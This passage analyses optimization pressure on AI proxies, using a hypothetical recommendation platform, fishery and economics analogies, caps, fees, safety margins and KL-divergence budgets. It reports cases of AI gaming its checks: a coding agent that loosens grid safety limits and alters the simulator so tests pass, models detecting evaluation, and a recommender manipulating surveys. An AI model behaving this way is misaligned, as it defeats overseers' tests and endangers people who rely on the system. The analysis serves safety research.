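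### When uncertainty argues for smaller steps

The limits on g also depend on the curvature of W, which is 1.2 here but which a real platform would have to estimate. If it were 3, the limit for prompt readings would fall from 1.67 to 0.67. *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy*, a 1967 paper by the economist William Brainard, gives a more general reason for small steps. It considers a policymaker who wants to hit a target with an instrument of uncertain strength.

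Suppose surveys show that viewers have lost 12 minutes of sleep a night. On average, each unit by which the platform lowers the pressure restores 4 minutes, but the true effect is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2. The platform wants to restore the 12 minutes exactly, because cutting too far wastes benefit, and it counts a miss by its square. If it cuts by u units, the expected squared miss is

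$$(12 - 4u)^2 + 4u^2$$

The first term comes from the average miss. The second comes from uncertainty about the effect, and it grows with the size of the cut because a larger cut multiplies any error. The obvious answer, u = 3, makes the first term zero and leaves an expected squared miss of 36. The best answer, u = 2.4, reduces the expected squared miss to 28.8. In general, the best step is the obvious one multiplied by ā²/(ā² + v), where ā is the average effect of a unit and v its variance. If the standard deviation is as large as the average effect, the platform should make only half the obvious cut. Economists call this reduction *attenuation*.

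That result concerns uncertainty about the remedy. Uncertainty about how the problem develops if left alone can have the opposite effect. Suppose each unit cut is now known to reduce sleep loss by 4 minutes, but any loss that remains is multiplied by an unknown factor ρ before the next review, perhaps because late-night viewing becomes a habit. The platform minimizes the squared sleep loss after the cut, plus the squared loss at the next review, plus 16u² for the benefit it gives up by cutting u units. If it knows that ρ is 1, the best cut is 2 units. If ρ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, its average is still 1, but the best cut rises to 2.25 because squaring the losses gives more weight to the case where ρ is 2.

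Robust control, a branch of control theory, looks for the policy with the least bad worst case across a set of possible models. A robust planner in this example would assume that ρ is 2 and cut by 2.5. The economist Marc Giannoni similarly found in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?* (2002) that a central bank's robust policy generally changes interest rates more strongly than a policy that ignores uncertainty. Robust control can also recommend smaller steps, since a planner whose worst case is very high curvature in the platform's loop would choose a smaller g. Before citing uncertainty as a reason to go slowly, the platform should ask whether it is unsure about the effect of its own correction or about how fast the harm grows while it waits.

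### Passive and active learning

The platform that split its viewers into two groups was already practising *active* adaptive management, in which managers choose some of their actions in order to learn. The U.S. Department of the Interior expects this learning to be fastest when managers use randomization, replication and controls. In *passive* adaptive management, managers pursue their objectives as well as they can with what they know and learn from whatever results they get.

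A passive platform would move all its viewers together and compare each survey with the one before. That works while the steps are large. But when the platform goes from 7.64 to 8.06, well-being rises by only 0.24 units, and the survey can be off by two units either way. From then on, the platform would probably be reacting to noise. The department warns that poor precision can both slow learning and produce evidence for the wrong decision.

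Active learning has a drawback, though, because keeping half the viewers one unit above the current pressure and half one unit below lowers average well-being by 0.6 per period. Engineers call this the *dual-control problem*, because the same action has to control a system and provide information about it. According to Williams and Brown (2018), Walters described adaptive management in these terms in 1986. On the platform, with groups one unit either side of the current pressure, survey errors can throw off the estimated marginal gain by 2, which can leave the platform 1.67 units from the best pressure. That lowers well-being by up to 1.7, and the experiment brings the total loss to about 2.3. With groups half a unit either side, the experiment barely lowers well-being, but the platform can end up 3.3 units off, for a total loss of 6.8. With groups two units either side, the estimates are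 more accurate, but the total loss is 2.8 because the experiment itself lowers well-being more.

It is sometimes best to spend nothing on learning. *Two-step adaptive management for choosing between two management actions* (Moore, Walker and colleagues, 2017) analyses a manager with a fixed budget who can first try both actions and monitor them, then spend the rest on whichever looks better. As measurements get noisier, the manager should spend a larger share on the trial, because extra samples help overcome the noise. Past a critical level of noise, the best amount to spend on the trial drops abruptly to zero, because no number of samples within the budget would improve the choice enough to justify their cost.

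The platform can cap such spending. Suppose it is unsure whether the loss is 0.1x² or 0.2x². In the second case, the best pressure is 7.14, and staying at 8.33 loses about one unit per period. Learning which case holds is therefore worth at most about one unit per period to a platform that would otherwise stay at 8.33, so an experiment that costs more than that indefinitely is a waste.

### How adaptive management has fared in practice

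The record of adaptive management is poor. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters (2007), one of its founders, counted more than 100 attempts, from saving endangered desert fish to protecting the Great Barrier Reef. Most had failed in the sense that no experimental programme ever started, and the handful that did start had serious problems with monitoring. He traced most of the failures to too little money for the extra monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and too few people willing to do the hard work of planning and running a programme. Since most of these programmes never ran, the count shows that institutions find adaptive management hard to set up, but it is much weaker evidence about how well it works once it is running.

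A legal duty to manage adaptively does not guarantee monitoring. In a comment published with *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters describes California's network of marine protected areas, where the law required an adaptive approach. Many people helped choose the sites, but he saw little commitment to the monitoring needed to show which of them, if any, worked.

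Other programmes monitor but do not act on the results. Nie and Schultz reviewed eight cases on US public lands and found that some agencies had made detailed, legally binding commitments, while others had written vague triggers that only led to a list of possible responses. They thought most of the cases were better described as contingency planning, since the agencies would respond to a bad reading without learning what had caused it. They also noted that agencies habitually seek discretion and some had used the language of adaptation to get more of it. The US Forest Service, for example, argued for flexible planning rules in 2005 and 2008 that dropped a binding standard for keeping wildlife populations viable.

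In *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, Fischman and Ruhl (2016) report that American courts have overturned some of the weaker versions of adaptive management, which they call "AM-lite", and have demanded more rigorous analysis to show that the promised learning is reasonably likely to happen. They also see a mismatch between the flexibility that adaptive management needs and administrative law's aims of transparency, public participation and finality. Nie and Schultz recommend setting enforceable triggers with timelines fixed in advance, and stating explicitly at the start who designs, carries out, interprets and pays for the monitoring. The same terms would suit a regulator's agreement with the platform, whether the regulator controls optimization pressure by direct orders or by a fee that it revises at each review.

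Reviews can also be too slow. The Interior Department cautions that learning fails if the system changes faster than managers learn about it. Suppose the best pressure on the platform rises by half a unit every period because viewers' habits change. A platform that reviews every period with g = 0.5 trails the best pressure by at most 0.83 units, for a loss of 0.4. If it reviews every fourth period with the same factor, it trails by 3.3 units just before each review, for a loss of 6.7. Developers who retrain a model every few weeks but measure its effect on users once a year may have the same problem as the platform that reviews every fourth period, and they could not fix it by improving the annual study.

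The regulation of duck hunting in the United States is the best-known success of this approach. Since 1995, officials have set the rules each year using several competing models of the duck population, and they update their confidence in each model after new counts. According to the Interior Department, the programme had unusual advantages from the start, including long-running surveys, well-developed models and a decision that already had to be made every year. Johnson and Pine attribute the scarcity of such successes to agencies' tendency to reward consistency and compliance, which makes a manager who revises a policy on new evidence appear to be admitting an earlier mistake. They want performance reviews to reward revisions instead.

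An online platform avoids some of these difficulties. It can split its viewers at random and survey them every week for far less money than it takes to count fish. But it still has the incentive problem, which may be worse if its managers earn bonuses for watch time, because they would have to report that the last increase went too far.

### When the monitor becomes a new proxy

Even the duck programme spent years pursuing a proxy. Its original objective was the largest sustainable harvest. Johnson and Pine report that managers later recognized this as a poor proxy for what stakeholders valued, which was hunters' participation and satisfaction. The counts were good and the updating worked, but the yearly reviews were not designed to question the objective.

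Optimizing an AI system can also distort the measurements used to monitor it. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that adaptive governance depends on measuring instruments staying reliable enough to guide adjustment, and that they do not stay reliable under sustained optimization pressure. Test questions have leaked into training data, as OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4, and some models can now detect that they are being evaluated.

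Their conclusion that every metric must decay goes further than their evidence, which comes mostly from public benchmarks that developers compete on. How fast a measure decays should depend on how much selection it faces. The platform's survey faces little selection as long as it is used only to set x, which is why the first step of the loop has that rule. Staff can still break the rule informally by keeping versions they know surveyed well.

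*Holdouts*, which are measurements that nobody sees while building or choosing the system, help to catch this. Suppose twenty versions of the recommender are equally good, and the survey error for each has a standard deviation of one unit. The version with the best result will look about 1.9 units better than it is, by luck. If the platform then surveys fresh viewers about that version alone, the advantage disappears on average. The gap between the two results shows how much of the apparent gain came from selection. But each reuse weakens the check. If each bad version has a 5 per cent chance of passing and the developer keeps submitting new ones until one passes, a bad version will more likely than not have passed within 14 attempts.

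A fresh sample does not help if the recommender has learned to influence the answers, for example by showing viewers something cheerful just before the survey. *Rotating measures* would work better. The platform could keep five measures, such as surveys, sleep records, long interviews, rates of return after a break and reports from family members, and draw one at random once the version is final. A version that has learned to game only one measure would pass a single review one time in five, and three in a row one time in 125. This assumes the measures have different weaknesses. If all five cover only current users, none will detect harm to people who have quit, so at least one should follow former users.

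Gasser and colleagues consider withheld and frequently updated tests necessary but not enough, because replacing a test that has stopped working does not explain why it stopped. They propose regular independent reviews of whether each measure still tracks its intended target, evaluators with different incentives, and expiry dates after which a measure lapses unless somebody revalidates it. Signs of trouble include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, top systems that all score nearly the same, and test scores that rise without real-world improvement. The platform could compare its cheap weekly survey with a few hundred long interviews every year and retire the survey when the two stop agreeing.

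Rotating the measures also complicates the correction loop. A reading on one measure cannot be compared with a baseline from another, so the platform needs a baseline for all five before it raises optimization pressure. It also has to estimate the marginal gain by comparing two groups on the same measure.

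## If divergence has a threshold: setting a cap and a safety margin

The correction loop that finds the best pressure in the smooth world is dangerous in the threshold world. Below T viewers suffer no loss, so the two test groups, at pressures of 3 and 5, report well-being of 25.5 and 37.5, and the platform measures a marginal gain of 6. (If T lies below 5, the test itself has already crossed it.) The rule of moving by half the gain takes the platform from 4 to 7. In the smooth world the same rule went only to 6.6, because a small loss to viewers reduced the measured gain. The move to 7 has a 37.5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. If it doesn't, the platform goes on to 8.5 and 9.25 and approaches 10. The chance that T lies below 10 is 75 per cent.

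At x = 7 the benefit is 45.5, compared with 32 at x = 4, but the platform's 37.5 per cent chance of losing 100 reduces the average net benefit to 8. At x = 10 the average is −25.

### The best permanent cap

Suppose the platform has to pick one pressure and keep it, whatever happens. For a cap x between 4 and 12, the chance that T lies below the cap is (x − 4)/8, so with a loss of L per period after a crossing, expected well-being is

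$$W(x) = 10x - 0.5x^2 - L\,\frac{x-4}{8}$$

One more unit of pressure adds about 10 − x in benefit and L/8 in expected loss. The two are equal at

$$x = 10 - \frac{L}{8}$$

With L = 100, each unit above 4 adds 12.5 to the expected loss but at most 6 to the benefit. The platform should therefore stay at 4, where well-being is 32. Even if it has overestimated the damage by a factor of two, 4 is still the best cap, because the best cap rises above 4 only when L is less than 48.

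When the loss is smaller, the best cap carries some risk of a crossing. With L = 30 the best cap is 6.25, where the chance of a crossing is 28 per cent and expected well-being is 34.5. A platform that wanted to rule out a crossing would stay at 4 and give up 2.5 units of expected well-being per period. So whether a threshold justifies the lowest possible cap depends on how large the jump is compared with the benefit of going further.

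### What a safety margin costs

The platform's best single estimate of T is the middle of its range, 8, so a cap of 4 leaves a safety margin of 4. If T is 8, the platform could have had a benefit of 48, and the margin reduces the benefit to viewers by 16 per period. If T is above 10, the reduction is 18. A platform that knew T from the start would get 45.5 per period on average over all the possible values, which is 13.5 more than it gets without knowing T. Finding out where T is would therefore be worth at most 13.5 per period.

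The margin should grow as the estimate gets worse, but only up to a point. In the table below, the middle estimate is always 8 and the loss is always 100.

| T is equally likely anywhere in | Best cap | Safety margin | Chance of crossing | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 exactly | 8 | 0 | 0% | 48 |
| 6 to 10 | 6 | 2 | 0% | 42 |
| 4 to 12 | 4 | 4 | 0% | 32 |
| 2 to 14 | 2 | 6 | 0% | 18 |
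| 0 to 16 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 23% | 7 |

In the last row, no pressure above zero is certain to be safe. Avoiding all risk would mean giving up the whole benefit, so the platform does better by accepting some risk. Economists have found the same pattern in more complex models. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) describes a lake model by Brozovic and Schlenker in which greater uncertainty first increases precaution and then reduces it. When the uncertainty is very large, managers can do little to prevent a crossing, so precaution gives up too much benefit for the small reduction in risk.

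In the first row, a platform that knows T is 8 would run at exactly 8, where any disturbance can push it over. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (To, 2026) studies a fishery with a fixed, known tipping point, below which the fish reproduce more slowly. In some cases the best plan is to fish the stock down to the tipping point and hold it there, but a small shock then causes a large fall in catches. The stock usually recovers. With *hysteresis*, however, it has to climb well above the tipping point before it reproduces normally again, so recovery takes a long time or requires giving up so much catch that it is no longer worth attempting. People therefore need some margin even when they know the threshold exactly, to allow for variation in the pressure or in the system.

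### How fisheries turn uncertainty into a margin

Few developers could assign a probability to every value of T. Fisheries managers can't do this for fish stocks either, so they use a simpler method. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fishing in the north-east Atlantic, sets two types of reference point (ICES, 2017). One is meant to keep a stock out of danger, and the other to achieve the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can support over the long run.

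The danger level is called Blim, the quantity of spawning fish below which the stock may no longer replenish itself properly. Scientists can only estimate how many fish are in the sea, so managers who waited for an estimate of exactly Blim would often act too late. ICES therefore sets a higher precautionary level, Bpa. Magnusson, a programmer of software for this calculation, gives the formula from the ICES guidelines as

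$$B_{pa} = B_{lim}\, e^{1.645\,\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard error of the estimated stock on a logarithmic scale. The number 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, where 95 per cent of values lie below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. If the estimated stock is at Bpa, managers can be 95 per cent sure that the true stock is above Blim. With σ = 0.2 the precautionary level is 39 per cent above the limit, and with σ = 0.4 it is 93 per cent above. Better surveys therefore allow more fishing, which gives the industry a reason to want them.

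ICES applies a similar rule to the rate of fishing. For whiting in the waters south and west of Ireland and in most of the English Channel, ICES (2025) advises managers to begin reducing fishing when the stock falls to Bpa, which is 50,818 tonnes. It also caps the fishing rate that would produce the maximum yield, so that the chance of the stock falling below Blim stays at five per cent or less.

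The platform can use the formula if it inverts it, because its danger lies above the threshold, not below it. If it estimates T at 8 with σ = 0.2, its cap is 8/1.39, or about 5.8. With σ = 0.4, the cap is 4.1. It could estimate σ from the spread between repeated training runs, provided the runs resemble the system it plans to deploy.

The five per cent risk limit is a convention, and it does not depend on how much harm crossing the threshold would do. If T is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 12, a five per cent risk allows a cap of 4.4. For L = 100 that cap is too loose, because expected well-being is 29.3 at x = 4.4 and 32 at x = 4. The cap is best only when L is about 45, and for L = 30 it is too strict. A regulator who uses a fixed percentage should set it lower for worse harms.

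The formula also covers only errors in measuring the stock, and the limit itself may be in the wrong place. Some species have an *Allee threshold*, a population size below which the animals breed so poorly that numbers keep falling even without fishing. ICES's *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference point* recommended always setting Blim above this threshold if it exists and scientists can estimate it. Participants at another ICES workshop raised concerns about a proposal to simplify the definition of Blim, so specialists do not agree on where the limit belongs.

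Limits also go out of date. ICES considers its maximum-yield points valid for only about five to ten years, according to its *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities* (2022), because predators, prey and climate all change. An AI developer who retrains a model every few months should expect a cap to expire far sooner. Politics can also weaken limits. In FishSec's *Addressing shortcomings in the current scientific advice* (2025), campaigners argue that neither the advice nor the fishery managers' requests that guide it fully reflect EU and UK law. Even a careful margin does little good if the people it restrains can choose which question the scientists answer.

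### A cap or a fee?

A regulator could also charge the platform a fee for each unit of pressure and let it choose its own level. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a fee is better and when a cap is. He pointed out that a regulator who knew everything could get the same result from either. They differ when the firm knows something the regulator doesn't, because a fee lets the firm adjust to what it knows and a cap holds the quantity fixed.

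Suppose the regulator is unsure how much viewers gain from pressure. The marginal benefit is equally likely to be 12 − x or 8 − x. The platform knows which, and its earnings rise and fall with that benefit. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the fee over the cap, in units of well-being per period, is then

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2c^2}\,(c - b)$$

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the marginal benefit, c is how steeply the marginal benefit falls as pressure rises, and b is how steeply the marginal damage rises. A fee is better if c is larger than b, and a cap is better if b is larger. Weitzman wrote the formula for goods such as clean air, where c describes the cost of providing the good and b describes the benefit.

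In the smooth world, σ² is 4, c is 1 and b is 0.2, so the fee is better than the cap by 1.6. The best cap is 8.33, which is 1.67 units from the true best pressure of either 10 or 6.67. With the best fee, 1.67 per unit, the platform chooses a pressure of 10.33 or 6.33, only a third of a unit from the true best.

Now suppose the regulator knows there is a threshold at 8. A fee of 2 per unit would hold the platform at 8 if the marginal benefit were 10 − x, as the regulator expects on average. But if the benefit is high, the platform pays the fee, raises the pressure to 10 and causes a loss of 100. A fee of 4 prevents that, but if the benefit is low, it pushes the pressure down to 4 and viewers lose 8 units. A cap of 8 gives the best result in both cases. Weitzman's examples of sharply curved benefits include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming.

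The argument for a cap is weaker when nobody knows where the threshold is. With T equally likely anywhere from 4 to 12 and L = 30, expected damage rises by 3.75 for every unit of pressure in that range. Its slope is constant, so b is zero, and a fee of 3.75 on each unit above 4 beats the best cap by 2 units per period. With L = 100, the right fee is 12.5 and the platform stays at 4, as it would under the cap. A sharp threshold therefore favours a cap if the regulator has a good idea of where it lies. If T could be anywhere over a wide range, a fee can do as well or better, because expected damage rises gradually instead of jumping.

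A cap has another advantage if the regulator's estimates are wrong. Under a fee, the pressure depends on how much the platform earns from each extra unit, so a regulator who misjudges those earnings can badly misjudge the pressure. Weitzman noted that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities, and he expected planners unsure about the curves to prefer quantities for that reason. He also observed that regulators may find it easier to check whether a firm has adopted a required technology than to measure its pollution.

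Two points weaken the case for a cap. The advantage of fees grows with the number of firms whose costs vary independently, because a single price leads firms that can cut back cheaply to cut back more. A cap also helps only if it limits the quantity that leads to the threshold. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report that Weitzman later found taxes better than catch quotas when the uncertainty concerns how fish reproduce. A quota limits the catch, but protecting the stock depends on how many fish are left in the sea, which a tax controls better.

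Regulators in different countries may have to choose at the same time. *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) found that each government does best to apply the same slope rule to its own costs and benefits, even when pollution crosses borders, as long as the governments' uncertainties are independent.

### Why a limited optimizer may beat both extremes

All these calculations assume that a threshold may exist. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect severe harm from a sufficiently capable AI system that pursues a fixed proxy. The paper studies *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the system brings them about.

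One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the software passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A capable agent can reduce the count by loosening the limits, and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The next real fault may black out the whole grid. An agent that did nothing, or acted at random, would be almost harmless, because damage on this scale takes skill.

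Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety level v, which lies between two reference results. The first, which they call the contemporary value, is the best average result of a policy that acts without knowing anything about the world or what people want. They describe such a policy as useless but benign, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and stays there. The second is the result of a highly capable system maximizing an objective unrelated to what people want, which is typically far worse.

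They then ask how much information about people's preferences the proxy must contain for a fully capable system to stay above v. Their lower bound is

$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

I is the information in bits. D_KL is the KL divergence, here between two weighted coins that land heads with probability v and ε respectively. The small number ε describes how well the world turns out under an unrelated objective (the average result plus half its standard deviation). p is the chance, averaged over the possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome if it tried.

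The 1/p comes from the need for fallback plans. Describing one safe outcome perfectly is of little use if that outcome turns out to be impossible. If each outcome is attainable one time in a million, the proxy has to rank about a million safe outcomes before the agent can expect to reach one.

With v = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the KL divergence is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits. A yes-or-no comparison between two answers carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on 90,000. But 4 million bits is only half a megabyte, and a large company could collect that many comparisons. For the grid agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures, with perhaps terabytes to describe one outcome and millions or billions of outcomes to list. Nobody has measured the numbers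 that determine whether the bound is prohibitive.

It also depends on strong assumptions:

- The system knows its environment and maximizes the proxy perfectly.
- The designer fixes the proxy beforehand and never updates it.
- What people value is statistically independent of what the system can bring about.
- The value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other.

The last assumption is the least realistic, since people who dislike one blackout will dislike a similar one. Marklund and colleagues relax it in a second theorem, where outcomes in the same group have the same value. They argue that the bound can remain just as large, but their argument assumes that an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them. If a group is as broad as "the lights stay on", and a capable agent can nearly always reach some outcome in it, p is close to one and most of the bound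 disappears. The disagreement is then about how far a system can generalize from the examples people give it, which the theorem does not settle.

Marklund and colleagues' other main result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", supports a cap more directly. The system maximizes λ times the proxy, minus a penalty equal to the KL divergence between its behaviour and that of an ignorant but harmless policy, so a larger λ means more optimization pressure. They prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero give better results than the contemporary value. The proof assumes only that some of the best ignorant policies sometimes do better than others in the real environment, and that there are finitely many policies and outcomes.

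So a suitably limited optimizer beats both no optimization and, under the conditions of the first theorem, unlimited optimization. The theorem supports having a cap, but it doesn't establish how large λ should be, how to find the proxy, or whether there is a threshold. In this set-up the system's behaviour changes continuously with λ, so the decline might be gradual or steep. Marklund and colleagues also suggest that updating the proxy while the system runs could be an alternative, but they leave open when that would prevent a catastrophe.

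### Does the risk of a jump always call for caution?

Economists who study fisheries and forests found that the threat of a collapse need not make people more careful. In 1988, William Reed modelled a fishery that may collapse without warning and showed that the threat has two opposite effects. Fishing less makes a collapse less likely, which favours restraint. But fish that may be gone next year are worth less as an investment, which favours catching them now. Overall, the threat can lead to either more or less fishing.

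Polasky and colleagues set out when each effect wins. Let s be the stock of fish, G(s) its natural growth and r the interest rate that the manager could earn elsewhere. Without any risk, the manager should keep the stock at the level where one more fish left in the sea adds as much growth as the money from selling it would earn in interest, so G′(s) = r. If a total collapse has a constant chance λ per unit of time, whatever the manager does, the condition becomes G′(s) = r + λ. The threat works just like a higher interest rate, and the manager keeps fewer fish. If the chance λ(s) falls as the stock grows, the condition is

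$$G'(s) = r + \lambda(s) + \frac{\lambda'(s)\,G(s)}{r + \lambda(s)}$$

The last term is negative and favours a larger stock. To see how the result changes, let G(s) = s(1 − s), so that the unfished stock is 1, and let r be 5 per cent. In each risky case below, the chance of collapse is 5 per cent when the stock is at one half.

| Chance of collapse | Best stock to keep |
|---|---|
| None | 0.475 |
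| 5%, whatever the stock | 0.450 |
| Falls slightly as the stock grows, λ = 0.055 − 0.01s | 0.462 |
| Falls steeply as the stock grows, λ = 0.1(1 − s) | 0.587 |

Caution is worthwhile only in the last row, where the manager has real influence over the risk. An AI developer who believes a rival will cross the threshold anyway is in much the same position as the manager in the second row, and has a motive to push harder while the benefits last. A cap that binds all competitors removes that motive, because it makes the risk depend on what they do together.

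Polasky and colleagues also considered a shift that slows the stock's growth but doesn't wipe it out. They found that if the chance of such a shift depends on the stock, the best policy is always more cautious than it would be without the threat. The fish are still in the sea after the shift, so the manager has no reason to rush to catch them beforehand. On the platform, if viewers stayed but trusted the recommendations less, that would resemble the slower growth, while a scandal that drove every viewer away at once would resemble a total collapse.

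Even this result depends on the assumption that twice the harvest is exactly twice as good. de Zeeuw and He (2015), in *Managing renewable resources facing the risk of regime shifts*, dropped that assumption and assumed that people prefer a steady income to large swings. The answer became ambiguous again, because the manager may want to consume either more or less before the shift. Caution is still optimal if an extra unit of stock reduces the risk enough.

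In a 2023 model by Arvaniti and colleagues, the planner is *present-biased*, meaning that it gives extra weight to the present every time it decides and cannot commit itself to a plan. A threshold still gives this planner a reason for restraint, but the present bias always outweighs it. The model predicts what an impatient planner will do, and it is a poor guide to what is good for the people who live with the results. It could even be an argument for a cap that outsiders enforce, since the planner cannot bind itself.

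The platform's own cap also depends on how heavily it discounts future losses. Suppose the loss of 100 begins ten periods after a crossing, and the platform values each period at 90 per cent of the one before. The loss then counts as about 35, and the best cap rises from 4 to 5.6. If the platform values each period at 97 per cent of the one before, the loss counts as 74 and the best cap stays at 4. A regulator who reviews a developer's proposed cap should therefore ask what discount rate the developer used.

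The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues more broadly in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because every option carries risks. A regulator that keeps a new drug off the market until it is proven safe protects patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. If the principle forbids any action that may cause serious harm, it forbids both approving the drug and withholding it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice some risks, such as those of new technology, more readily than others.

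A cap on the platform can create this kind of risk. Suppose that at a cap of 4 some viewers leave for an unregulated rival that runs at x = 10, where their expected well-being is −25, while at a cap of 5 they all stay. Expected well-being on the platform is 32 at a cap of 4 and 25 at a cap of 5, where the lower figure includes the 12.5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. If more than about 12 per cent of viewers would leave at a cap of 4, the looser cap is better for viewers as a whole.

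Defenders of precaution can answer that the objection applies far more to the Wingspread version than to the milder Rio version, which already asks for cost-effective measures. They can also count the risks of the cap itself, as in the example of the rival. This is a good reply, but defenders who make it concede a lot, because a principle that weighs harms on both sides begins to look like ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

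Precaution still has a separate role when the possible harms are very unequal and nobody can estimate their probabilities. On the platform, viewers never lose more than 18 units per period by staying at 4, while the loss from crossing the threshold may have no known upper limit. For such cases, Sunstein accepts an "anti-catastrophe principle", under which people guard against the worst outcome when they cannot estimate how likely it is. He and a defender of caps might still disagree about which AI systems it applies to. Someone proposing a strict cap should be able to describe the catastrophe and how optimization could lead to it, as Marklund and colleagues did for the electricity grid, and should also say who would be worse off under the cap.

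## Ways of limiting optimization pressure, and how each fails

The calculations so far have treated optimization pressure as a variable, x, that a developer can set directly. In real systems, a developer who wants to respect a cap has to limit something it can count, such as the number of candidate outputs it picks from or the computing power it uses for training. Some of these quantities measure pressure reasonably well, while others only tend to rise with it. Any of them can stay low while the gap between the proxy and the target grows.

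### A budget for KL divergence

Developers who train language models on a proxy commonly limit how far training can move the model from a *reference policy*. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its outputs, and the reference is usually the same model before that training. Developers measure the distance by KL divergence. If the reference policy produces output y with probability Q(y) and the trained policy produces it with probability P(y), the KL divergence is

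$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Suppose the platform's old recommender opened with a cliffhanger on 10 per cent of evenings and the new one does so on 50 per cent. Using natural logarithms, the KL divergence of the new recommender from the old is 0.5·log 5 + 0.5·log(5/9), or 0.51 nats. If the new one always opens with a cliffhanger, the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats. A developer can cap the divergence at a budget K, or subtract a multiple of it from the reward and adjust the multiple until the divergence settles near a chosen value.

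Gao and colleagues plotted quality against this divergence but found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible answer has a true quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any given question. Whatever method the developer uses, the average gain in true quality over the reference is at most

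$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

K matters because a system with a small budget cannot move far enough from the reference to favour the best answers. M matters because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question at hand, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average. Aouad and colleagues also construct sets of comparisons that come within a constant factor of this ceiling, so it is not far too generous. They conclude that K should grow only with the logarithm of the data. With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, the figures are:

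| Comparisons M | Largest useful budget K (nats) | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5 |

Ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more nats. With 100,000 comparisons, raising K from 7.6 to 30 does not raise the ceiling on the gain. The ceiling levels off and never falls, because it is the best anyone could do with the data. A real reward model makes its own errors, so the actual gain can peak earlier and then decline.

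To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. It compared 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then used each proxy to choose among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. In one version the proxy picked the highest-scoring of N answers, and in the other it gave more weight to answers with higher scores. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the highest quality reached, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M.

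A line in log M fit almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, and statistical tests could not tell the two fits apart for that proxy. Log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over so short a range the two curves have nearly the same shape. With larger proxies and consistent judgements, √(log M) did fit significantly better. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the judgements, the fit fell to between 94.7 and 96.3 per cent. These fits are for the height of the peak, so the advice about the budget rests mainly on the theory. The experiments also did not include human judges or reinforcement learning.

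### How a small KL divergence can hide a large failure

A KL budget limits the average change in behaviour, but a rare change can be enough to break the link between proxy and target. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, even though their true reward can be no better than the reference policy's.

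The proof takes a very high score t and a constant c, and sets the probability of scoring above t to c/t. However large t is, this adds at least about c to the average score. Suppose that under the platform's old recommender, a fault in the minute counter has probability 1/t³ of crediting a clip with more than t minutes. A new recommender exploits the fault and gets more than 1,000 minutes on one evening in 100. This raises the average score by about 15 minutes, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the old recommender. Another recommender gets more than a million minutes on one evening in 100,000. It also raises the average by about 15 minutes, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats, and on nearly all evenings viewers see exactly what they saw before.

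With normally distributed errors, the first recommender would need about 5,000 nats, because the reference would almost never produce such scores. Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors have thin tails and are independent of true quality, a KL penalty works as intended, and loosening it keeps improving the outcome, provided quality has no upper limit.

They then examined two open reward models with tens of thousands of random and machine-written texts and an automated search for high-scoring ones. Most results suggested thin tails, and one was ambiguous. A policy that produced the best text from the search one time in a hundred would use 13 nats to gain about 0.02 in reward. The search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so this is encouraging evidence about these two models but doesn't guarantee the same for others.

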